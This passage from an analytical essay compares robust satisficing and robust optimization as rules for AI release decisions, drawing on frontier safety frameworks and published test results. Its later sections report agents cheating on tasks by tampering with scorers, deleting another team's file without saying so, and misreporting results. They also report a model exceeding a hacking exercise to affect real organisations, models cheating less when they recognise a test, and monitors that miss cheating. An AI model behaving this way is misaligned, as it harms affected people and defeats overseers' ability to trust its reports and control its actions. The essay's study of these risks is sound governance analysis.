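So for any radius, some target leads to the same decision. The weak kind of dominance, in which for any radius some target does at least as well, therefore holds even if robust satisficing has no practical advantage. Under further conditions, each target also has a radius that leads to the same decision, so the two rules can produce exactly the same set of decisions. Any difference in a test must then come from how the researchers chose the settings, or from approximations they used when a problem was too hard to solve exactly. Zhou also co-wrote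 this proof.

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, found a similar match for decisions that rely on a machine learning model's forecasts. They score the errors in the model's past forecasts. If 95 percent of those errors scored below 2, for example, the uncertainty set contains every value that would score below 2. The set will contain the true value about 95 percent of the time if future errors resemble past ones. Robust satisficing can use the same score as its measure of distance. When the uncertainty affects only the quantity being optimized and some standard mathematical conditions hold, each reliability level has a matching target. The fragility is how much the worst-case result worsens when the set is made one unit larger, like the 5 points per unit of h for staged release.

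Zhao and colleagues report gains of 23.2 to 97.7 percent over robust optimization with cruder uncertainty sets on a simulated packing problem. These gains show the value of building the set well, but they don't show which rule is better. Trusting the forecast outright gave slightly better results on average than the new method. In a second test, on real data from an online grocer, the new method made inventory decisions more reliable and lowered costs. The researchers also found that adjusting the scores for the likely size of each error could backfire when the model predicting those sizes was unreliable.

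### What the statistics prove

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, did not invent the rule, and they provide its first general statistical guarantees. They set the target at (1 + ε) times the lowest average loss in the data, where ε is the extra loss the decision maker will tolerate. With a chosen probability, the decision's true average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss, J, by at most:

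ε × J + (2 + ε) × L × r

Here L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and r is a distance that shrinks as the sample grows. If the decision maker faces a different distribution from the one that produced the data, the limit rises by (2 + ε) × L × d, where d is the distance between the two distributions.

If J is 10, ε is 0.1, L is 5 and r is 0.2, the excess loss is at most 3.1. If the true distribution has moved by 1 unit, the limit rises to 13.6, which is more than the lowest achievable loss. Without that shift, the limit falls to its lowest value, 2, as ε approaches zero, where robust satisficing amounts to minimizing average loss on the data. The formula therefore limits a robust satisficer's excess loss, but it doesn't show that robust satisficing beats minimizing average loss, let alone robust optimization.

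Li and colleagues tested robust satisficing in simulations where they predicted a number from several features. With ten features and few observations, it had smaller errors than the plain method, but this advantage shrank as the sample grew. In another test, they changed the true relationship between the features and the number after collecting the data. Robust satisficing did about the same or slightly worse after small changes, and almost always better after large ones.

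That second result depends on the kind of change they chose. They moved the true coefficients towards zero, and robust satisficing pulls its estimates the same way. They say they chose this change because both robust methods tend to produce estimates closer to zero. If the true coefficients had moved away from zero, the pull would probably have made the predictions worse.

They then compared robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimization. In this problem, each target for robust satisficing has a matching radius for distributionally robust optimization that produces the same predictions, and the two methods had comparable smallest errors. But when the settings were up to 15 percent away from their best values, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for distributionally robust optimization and only to 0.125 for robust satisficing.

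Robust satisficing stayed ahead of the plain method until ε was about 40 percent above its best value, while distributionally robust optimization stayed ahead until its radius was about 12 percent too large. This is the best evidence that robust satisficing has a practical advantage, because nobody knows the ideal setting in advance. But the comparison assumes that people misjudge a target and a radius by similar percentages, and the percentages depend on the scale. Raising ε by 40 percent raises the target by only 9 percent.

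### A test that each rule sometimes wins

In the pricing simulations by Ma and colleagues, robust satisficing earned the seller more than robust optimization when most buyers placed a low value on the product, or when plentiful data kept the true distribution close to the reference distribution. Robust optimization earned more in the other cases. Long co-wrote the study, and the result is more credible because he reported cases where his own method did worse.

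A seller who uses robust satisficing sells more often to buyers who value the product less, and the extra sales pay off if most real buyers are like that. To tell whether they are, the seller would have to know something about the real buyers, and could then use that knowledge to improve the reference distribution.

The available options can matter more than the rule. Both rules recommend drawing the price at random from a range. If the reference distribution spreads buyers' valuations evenly between $0 and $1 and the revenue target is $0.20, random pricing has a fragility of 0.56, while any single fixed price has a fragility of at least 2.

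### Searching for the widest satisfactory region

Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, study a problem closer to info-gap theory. Their example is a cake recipe. Professionals measure precisely while developing it, but people at home won't, so the best recipe is the one that stays good enough under the largest measuring errors. Because each trial is expensive, the researchers use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next trial.

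The researchers compared their method with StableOpt, which looks for the best worst case within a fixed horizon, and AdveRS-2, an older satisficing method. They ran each method 30 times on five problems, with 20 trials for each input the designer controls. The score is the largest error any design can tolerate minus the error a given design can tolerate, so lower is better.

| Problem | Threshold | New method | AdveRS-2 | StableOpt |
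|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (a standard test function) | low | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Branin | high | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Robot pushing an object | low | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Robot pushing an object | high | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On the other three problems, the new method's score rounded to zero at both thresholds, and StableOpt's was between 0.02 and 0.05. AdveRS-2 beat the new method in three of the four rows above, though by margins that chance could explain.

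StableOpt lost every test, but the score measures tolerable error, which the new method maximizes and StableOpt doesn't. Kinnunen and colleagues also gave StableOpt the largest tolerable error as its horizon, which nobody would know in practice. With that horizon, a perfect worst-case search should find a design with much the same guarantee, because the horizon and the threshold match. So StableOpt's poor scores probably have more to do with which designs it tests and how it handles the edges of the design space than with any weakness in robust optimization as a rule.

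An ordinary search for the maximum is more efficient than the new method when the threshold is close to the highest achievable value, because all the satisfactory designs then lie near the maximum. The researchers also have no proof that the new method will eventually find the best design.

### From many decisions to one release

Most of these studies score a rule by its average result on new data, and a good average doesn't show that a decision is robust. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) prove in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* that one can always beat the plain sample average on new data by considering optimistic models, which assume the best case near the data, as well as pessimistic ones, which assume the worst. But optimistic decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model, so the decision with the better average may be more fragile.

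Choosing a setting only by its average result can also miss a chance to reduce variability. In an example from *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), settings larger than the one with the best average made results on new data less variable while barely worsening that average.

For a major AI release, the larger obstacle is the lack of data for tuning. On the invented record of ten earlier releases, full release averages 72 points and staged release 63, so cross-validation on average results would favour a target or radius that leads to full release. If the true rate had been 11 times the measured rate in one of the eight cases where the tests were accurate, full release would average 52 and staged release 58, and the tuning would favour staged release. If such a failure happens in one release out of 20, a record of ten releases has about a 60 percent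 chance of containing no example of it.

Averages are also a poor guide when later successes can't repair the damage from one bad release.

The tests are more relevant to decisions that a developer makes often and with plenty of data, such as how strict to make a filter that blocks harmful requests. With thousands of labelled requests, the developer could use cross-validation to tune the target for robust satisficing and the radius for robust optimization, then see which rule works better. But people trying to get past the filter will change how they write their requests, and the held-out data will only contain what they have already tried.

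## Which rule do today's AI deployment frameworks resemble?

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, make release decisions under written frameworks. Most of the rules in these frameworks require a company to strengthen its safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Neither the companies nor the EU describes these rules as robust satisficing or robust optimization, so matching them to either is a matter of interpretation.

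A pass/fail requirement is a form of satisficing, because any option that meets it counts as good enough. It becomes robust satisficing only if someone measures how wrong the estimates could be before the option would fail. Suppose a regulator adopts the limit of 50 points of harm from the release example. If the harm estimate is right, full and staged release both pass, and a simple pass/fail test treats them the same even though full release has much less room for error.

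### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives a recent example of a threshold being applied. The company concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the first time it had placed a model at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release rather than ruling it out.

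*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies attach different consequences to crossing a capability threshold. In the 2025 frameworks it reviews, crossing one of Meta's thresholds led to "do not release" or "stop development", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI required stricter safeguards at each higher threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the Critical Capability Levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as also triggering stricter safety requirements.

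A company can misjudge which side of a threshold a model is on. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that it did. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

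Anthropic has since redefined that threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a company crosses it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research probably doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

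*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the amendment concerns the company's overall progress rather than a single model. Acting on expected progress works somewhat like a safety margin, since the stricter requirements apply before any model has demonstrated the ability.

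### What a model must pass

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was close to a simple pass/fail rule. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

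The recommendation is satisficing, with an outcome threshold stated in words instead of numbers. Whether a company has met it depends on who judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide. The company also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. This goes beyond a gate, which tests only whether the risk is low enough, so that a large benefit can't make up for failing it.

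The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resemble expected utility more than either robust rule, because they include claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The report also lists ways these judgements could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Robust satisficing would also require working out how often models could recognise tests before the risk became unacceptable.

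The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also relies on requirements. Developers compare their estimate of each risk with acceptance criteria they set beforehand. They can express the estimate in any suitable form, such as a label like "moderate" or a range of probabilities and damages. Ziosi and colleagues explain that if a risk is still unacceptable after developers add safeguards, developers should add more, stop the deployment or withdraw the model. Developers must also record their reasons for going ahead.

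The AI Act itself makes little allowance for the benefits in the release example. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, criticizes it for having no mechanism to assess benefits to society alongside risks. That may be reasonable for a regulator that only wants to prevent unacceptable harm, but the regulator can't use such a rule to tell when the benefits lost by holding a model back outweigh the harm prevented.

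### Safety margins

A safety margin is the part of a framework that comes closest to robust satisficing. The EU Code requires one, and Ziosi and colleagues list the errors it should cover:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The testers may have failed to draw out everything it can do.
- Users may get round the safeguards or switch them off.

These errors can compound. In an invented example, weak testing could halve the measured harm rate, later improvements could raise the true rate by a factor of 1.5, and users who get round the safeguards could double it again. The true rate could then be six times the measured rate. If the margin covered only weak testing, the worst-case harm from full release would be 40 points, within the regulator's limit of 50. If the margin covered all three errors, full release would fail at 120 points, while staged release would pass at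 30.

Requiring a margin of a given size is consistent with both rules, because requiring a robustness of at least 5 is equivalent to limiting the worst case at h = 5. But a required margin only removes options. Either rule would then rank the remaining options, whereas a developer under the Code can choose the most profitable one.

Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the margin, and so don't allow for errors in their tests or unexpected failures of their safeguards. Anthropic once had a numerical margin in its first policy, which called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next capability threshold, measured by how far the company could scale up the model before it reached the threshold. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its methods couldn't predict buffers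 with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities because, it said, the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Critics of info-gap theory raise the same difficulty when they point out that someone has to judge whether a given robustness is enough. The company still had to make that judgement after dropping the number, but outsiders could no longer check it as easily. Calculating a margin from test results is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

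### The strongest plausible attacker

The frameworks come closest to robust optimization when they address deliberate attacks on a model. For models that greatly speed up research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against the "strongest plausible threat actors" not bound by a credible safety regime. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

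The word "plausible" has the same role as h in robust optimization, because it determines which attackers the developer has to plan for. Anthropic has changed that set before, when it excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the security standard that applied to its models at the time. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that an employee stealing a model was less likely to cause this. If that argument was wrong, a company could have fully met the standard and still been exposed to harm from insider theft.

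A developer also needs a way to find out what a strong attacker could do. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders to find such weaknesses and has hundreds of participants. Anthropic built an automated system to search for them and says it reached the goal in October 2026.

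This is a search for the worst case, but it can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack found, since someone with a new idea may do more damage. The comparison with the bug bounty is still more informative than reporting only a pass, because it gives outsiders some idea of how hard the company looked.

OpenAI's new monitoring, which provides this kind of protection, has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

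### Allowances for rivals

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. Its policy now makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
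| It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to pause. The first two commitments also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The company is therefore less likely to be bound to delay when it is uncertain about rivals, although it tends to need more protection when it is uncertain about attackers.

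This makes the outcome threshold depend on other companies, unlike the fixed threshold that Mogensen and Thorstad preferred. Anthropic's policy also considers how much risk the company adds when rivals already pose a high risk, using what it calls marginal risk analysis to compare the risk from its own models with the risk that other models pose anyway. If this comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and the company must publish how the comparison affected its assessment. These conditions make it harder to use rivals as an excuse, but they don't restore the fixed threshold.

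Comparing the parts of the frameworks with the decision rules gives the following picture.

| Part of a framework | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | None by itself, since it only decides which requirements apply |
| Pass/fail condition for release | Satisficing |
| Required safety margin of a stated size | A minimum robustness, or equally a worst-case limit |
| Protection against the strongest plausible attacker | Robust optimization |
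| Claims that harm is unlikely or low in expectation | Expected utility, usually without numbers |
| Commitments that depend on rivals | Satisficing with a threshold that moves |

### Finding a release that everyone accepts

Deployment gates become harder to pass when several stakeholders each have their own. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder finds them acceptable. Their main idea is that a developer can mix options, for example by sending 90 percent of requests to a high-performing but riskier model and 10 percent to a more robust one.

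In one of their examples, three stakeholders each give three options a value between 0 and 1 and set a minimum. They judge a mixture by its average value. The last column shows a mixture of 25 percent option 1, 60 percent option 2 and 15 percent option 3.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
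| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

At least one stakeholder rejects each option by itself, but all three accept the mixture.

The developer doesn't need to know any of these numbers. It proposes a mixture and asks each stakeholder for a yes or no. When someone refuses, it shifts the proportions between an option that person accepts and one they reject until the answer changes, which reveals their limit. It then proposes a mixture that respects all the limits found so far. Choo and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with either a mixture that everyone accepts or proof that none exists. No such mixture exists, for example, if one stakeholder insists that option 1 get at least 60 percent of requests and another insists on the same for option 2. The developer should then design a better option, perhaps with more safeguards.

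This is satisficing among several people, and it extends to robust satisficing. Suppose the stakeholders relied on test results that were too favourable, so that every value in the table could be too high by up to h. Any mixture's average value could then fall by up to h, so its robustness is its smallest margin over any stakeholder's minimum. That margin is 0.02 for the mixture in the table. A mixture of about 23.7, 60.1 and 16.2 percent would give each stakeholder a margin of about 0.03, the largest possible, so robust satisficing would choose it. Even this mixture leaves little room for error, which one couldn't tell from the three approvals alone.

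Mixing works only when averages are what matter. An attacker who wants the riskier model can keep sending requests until one reaches it, so routing a tenth of the traffic to a safe fallback gives little protection. The procedure also does not specify who counts as a stakeholder, and people outside the company may have no vote.

### The case for and against simple gates

A gate is easy to understand, and outsiders can often check whether a company obeyed it. They would find it harder to check an info-gap analysis, in which the company chooses the estimate, the threshold and the scale of the errors. Setting a gate in advance also prevents the company from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results. Ziosi and colleagues add that consistent criteria would let outsiders compare developers. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of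 catastrophic accidents.

A waiting period is simpler still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait doesn't depend on a test result, so it applies even if an estimate is mistaken.

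But a rule that is easy to check can still be too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that a dangerous level of self-improvement is six model generations away, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic has also gone further than its fixed rules. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up.

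Precise gates can also be hard to write. Anthropic says its automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice between April and July 2026. It dropped fixed lists of required safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid, and now asks for arguments instead. Arguments can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but they lack some of the clarity that made gates attractive.

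Many companies plan to present such arguments as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may give false confidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but staff under time pressure can now have AI produce a convincing one that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision makers.

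Another weakness is that gates usually treat each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a whole release or whether lower risks elsewhere could offset it. Under info-gap theory, one unacceptable risk would block the release. That rule suits catastrophic risks better than minor ones, where a trade-off may be sensible.

Mengesha objects most to what happens after a gate fails. Companies' policies control their own releases well, Mengesha argues, but adapt poorly when an assumption turns out to be wrong. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself out of a company's control without managing to improve itself. A policy with separate gates for cybersecurity and biology has no clear response to either event. The gates may also be weaker than Mengesha suggests, because Mengesha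 credits the companies with firm promises to halt when safeguards are missing, which describes Anthropic's earlier policy better than its current one.

Companies have little incentive to fix this, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha notes that in experiments where groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe, contributions collapsed when people didn't know where the danger point was. AI companies that disagree about which capabilities are dangerous may behave the same way.

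Mengesha recommends testing these policies with Robust Decision Making, but there is little experience to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues find that even established methods from reliability engineering and hazard analysis have had limited use in frontier AI. The best evidence for Robust Decision Making comes from fields such as water planning, where analysts have usable models of the system.

Mengesha also proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. The registry would cover only crises that someone had thought of, but it could reveal before a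 crisis that one organisation's plan depends on help that another does not intend to give.

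## What would it take to apply either rule to an AI release or scale-up?

To calculate how much error a real release could tolerate, a developer needs a measured estimate, an outcome threshold and a way to measure how far the truth could be from the estimate. Robust optimization also needs a range of error. With info-gap theory, a developer can calculate robustness without that range, but needs it to judge whether the robustness is enough.

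Public tests of AI agents now provide some of the estimates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

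Suppose a company will use an agent only if it cheats in at most 5 percent of tasks (an invented limit). If the true rate is u times the measured rate, the largest tolerable u is 5 percent divided by the measured rate.

| Model | Measured rate | Largest tolerable u | Robustness | Worst-case rate at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6.25 | 5.25 | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.22 | 0.22 | 8.2% |
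| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.63 | 0 | 16% |

Astra and Fable meet the limit if their measured cheating rates are right, but Fable fails if its true rate is more than about 1.2 times the measured one. Gemini fails even at its measured rate, so its robustness is 0.

Measuring the error as a multiple makes sense if the testers missed a share of the cheating they were looking for. If they left out a whole kind of cheating, adding percentage points makes more sense, because the amount they missed has no fixed relation to the measured rate. Astra would then remain acceptable with an error of up to 4.2 points, and Fable with up to 0.9. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but a company that thinks an untested kind of cheating could add 5 points should reject both models.

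The mix of tasks also matters, because Gray Swan's rate is an average over its scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent. If a fifth of the company's work resembled that scenario, the agent would cheat in 20 percent of its tasks.

Even on Gray Swan's own scenarios, a measured rate may be too low by chance. If each rate came from 1,000 independent runs, another invented figure, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that Astra's true rate was below about 1.4 percent and Fable's below about 5.3 percent, so chance alone could eliminate Fable's margin.

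### What a cheating rate leaves out

A limit on the rate of cheating treats all cheating as equally bad. Faisal describes an agent that, when told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Much other misbehaviour does no damage. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 3.4 percent of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 40.7 percent as negligible. These shares are rough, because nobody verified the complaints and people may post more often about serious incidents. But if a severe incident counts for 100 points, a significant one for 10 and a minor one for 1, severe incidents account for about 62 percent of the total harm.

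The acceptable cheating rate also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month, can accept 100 severe incidents, and expects 3.4 percent of cheating cases to be severe. The model can cheat on at most about 0.3 percent of tasks, and even Astra cheats more often than that. If the company runs only 10,000 tasks a month, it can accept a rate of 29 percent, and Gemini 4 Neon is well below that.

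Severity can also change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

Some failures aren't on the testers' list, so no value of u covers them. In August 2026, AISI reported a test in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network to measure the model's cyber skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards,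 so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

The choice of which transcripts to include can change an incident rate more than any plausible error in counting the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic first found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests where the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower. A developer deciding whether to let agents do security work with internet access should start from the higher rate.

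### How far off could a test be?

Monitors miss some cheating. The UK institute, AISI, uses a language model to review each run and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The American standards agency NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. With methods like these, the true rate is more likely to be above the measured rate than below it.

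Audits of the same benchmark can disagree widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successes involved cheating, about eleven times the 3.4 percent found in an earlier audit. The audits covered different models, so part of the gap may be a real difference in behaviour. If Astra's measured rate on Gray Swan's test were too low by the same factor, its true rate would be almost 9 percent. The company's instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis added strict rules against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more.

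A test can also overstate the danger. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. A developer that used these results to predict harm after release would have to allow for values of u below 1.

Errors also arise because models recognise tests, and experiments can show roughly how large those errors are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 percent when one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the finding tentative.

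A developer could turn such results into a range of error. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, and let k be its cheating rate in those runs divided by its rate in the others. If nothing in real use makes the model suspect a test, and the runs are otherwise alike:

u = 1 / (1 - a + a × k)

The task that peralice used suggests a k of about 0.2. The developer might set a at 43 percent, the share of audit transcripts in which Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. With those inputs, u is about 1.5, which exceeds Fable's margin. If the model suspected a test in every run, u would be about 4.9, which is still within Astra's margin. These inputs come from different models and tasks, so the result only illustrates the method. Developers rarely publish both a and k. *Anthropic should measure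 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic reported the 43 percent, used here as a, but gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is needed for k.

Comparing benchmarks gives another rough range. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1 percent for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On an unfinished benchmark by peralice's group, Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent. Both models meet the 5 percent limit on the first benchmark and exceed it on the second. Reviewers can also be fooled. At first, peralice took some of Fable's flagged runs for grading errors because the model's explanations sounded honest, and only later noticed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

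### Forecasts that miss in one direction

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has nothing to test yet, so it has to forecast what the model will be able to do. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Result / forecast |
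|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | 2.9 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | 2.3 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | 1.1 |

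The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

If past forecasts have erred in only one direction, the uncertainty set should extend from the forecast only in that direction. Suppose the developer in the release example forecasts that u will be 2 for a larger model, and that past results ranged from one to three times the forecast. The set should then run from 2 to 6. A set of the same width centred on the forecast would run from 0 to 4.

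| Uncertainty set | Full release | Staged release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 20 to 100 | 50 to 70 | 10 |
| 2 to 6 | -20 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 10 |

Robust optimization picks staged release with either set, but its guaranteed value is 40 rather than 50. The lower end of the set also matters, because full release beats staged release only when u is below 2. The one-sided set contains no such value, so full release is dominated in that set.

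Under info-gap theory, a forecast that is usually too low makes every option look more robust than it is. With a threshold of 40 and a forecast of u = 2, staged release has a robustness of 4 and full release has a robustness of 1. If the developer corrects the forecast to 4, the middle of the one-sided set, the robustness of staged release falls to 2, and full release misses the threshold even if the forecast is exactly right.

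The developer shouldn't assume that this error will continue. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he was unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. Because these misses share a cause, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. By the end of 2025 he had adjusted, and his forecasts became more accurate. A developer that applied the old correction to the improved forecasts would expect too much progress. The leaders of AI companies were, if anything, slightly too optimistic about the pace, so a company that relies on its own leaders' timelines might need to correct in the other direction. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. A model that improves faster than expected won't necessarily do more harm than expected, because its safeguards can improve too.

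### Holding back carries risks too

The release example treats holding back as worth 10 points whatever u is. This is realistic only if nothing gets worse while the developer waits. Suppose rivals release similar models, their tests missed the same harms, and people who can't use the developer's model use the rivals' models instead. Holding back might then be worth 10 - 2u.

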